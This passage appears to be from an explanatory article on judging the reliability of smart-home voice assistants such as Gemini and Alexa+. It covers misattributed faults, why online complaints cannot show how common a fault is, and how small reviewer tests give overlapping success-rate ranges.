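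An assistant that says "Nothing is playing" while music is playing may have an outdated or missing record of what the speaker is doing, or it may have checked the wrong speaker.

Users may also blame Gemini for faults that have little to do with it. If a lamp doesn't respond because the link to its maker's account has expired, the user will probably report that Gemini can't control the lamp. In April, Google wrote that hidden connection errors often cause slow responses and "offline" messages. It added a prompt to the Home app that appears when an account link has expired.

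### Complaints and reviews

Complaints such as the Spotify posts can show that a fault exists and describe it well, but not how common it is, because nobody counts the requests that worked. If a fault affects one in 1,000 of 10 million homes, and one in 100 of those 10,000 affected homes complains online, there will be 100 posts about an assistant that works normally in 99.9% of homes. A fault in half of all homes could produce fewer posts if it were hard to notice. For example, people notice the wrong song immediately, but they may never find out that the assistant turned on the heating when they only asked a question about it.

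Companies can see both failures and successes, and Xiaomi published such a comparison for its app. Outsiders have to run their own tests, and a reviewer's test is usually too small to show which of two good assistants is better. If one assistant carries out 48 of 50 commands, its true success rate could plausibly be from 87% to 99%. If another carries out 45, the range is 79% to 96%. These ranges overlap, so the second assistant could be the better one. Testing more commands in the same home narrows the ranges but does not show how well the assistants would work in a home with different devices, voices and room names.

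Many published comparisons give good reasons to choose a product but don't count how often each assistant carries out commands correctly. For example, Roepel (2026), in *Google Gemini Vs. Alexa Plus*, preferred Gemini for its price, its range of compatible devices and its support for older speakers. She also cited users who found that Alexa+ worked poorly on older Amazon devices.

Google releases changes every couple of weeks, so even a careful test goes out of date quickly. Roepel's comparison appeared on November 9. On November 17, users were complaining that Gemini could not play the right song, and on November 25, Google announced that the faster home commands had reached all its early-access users.
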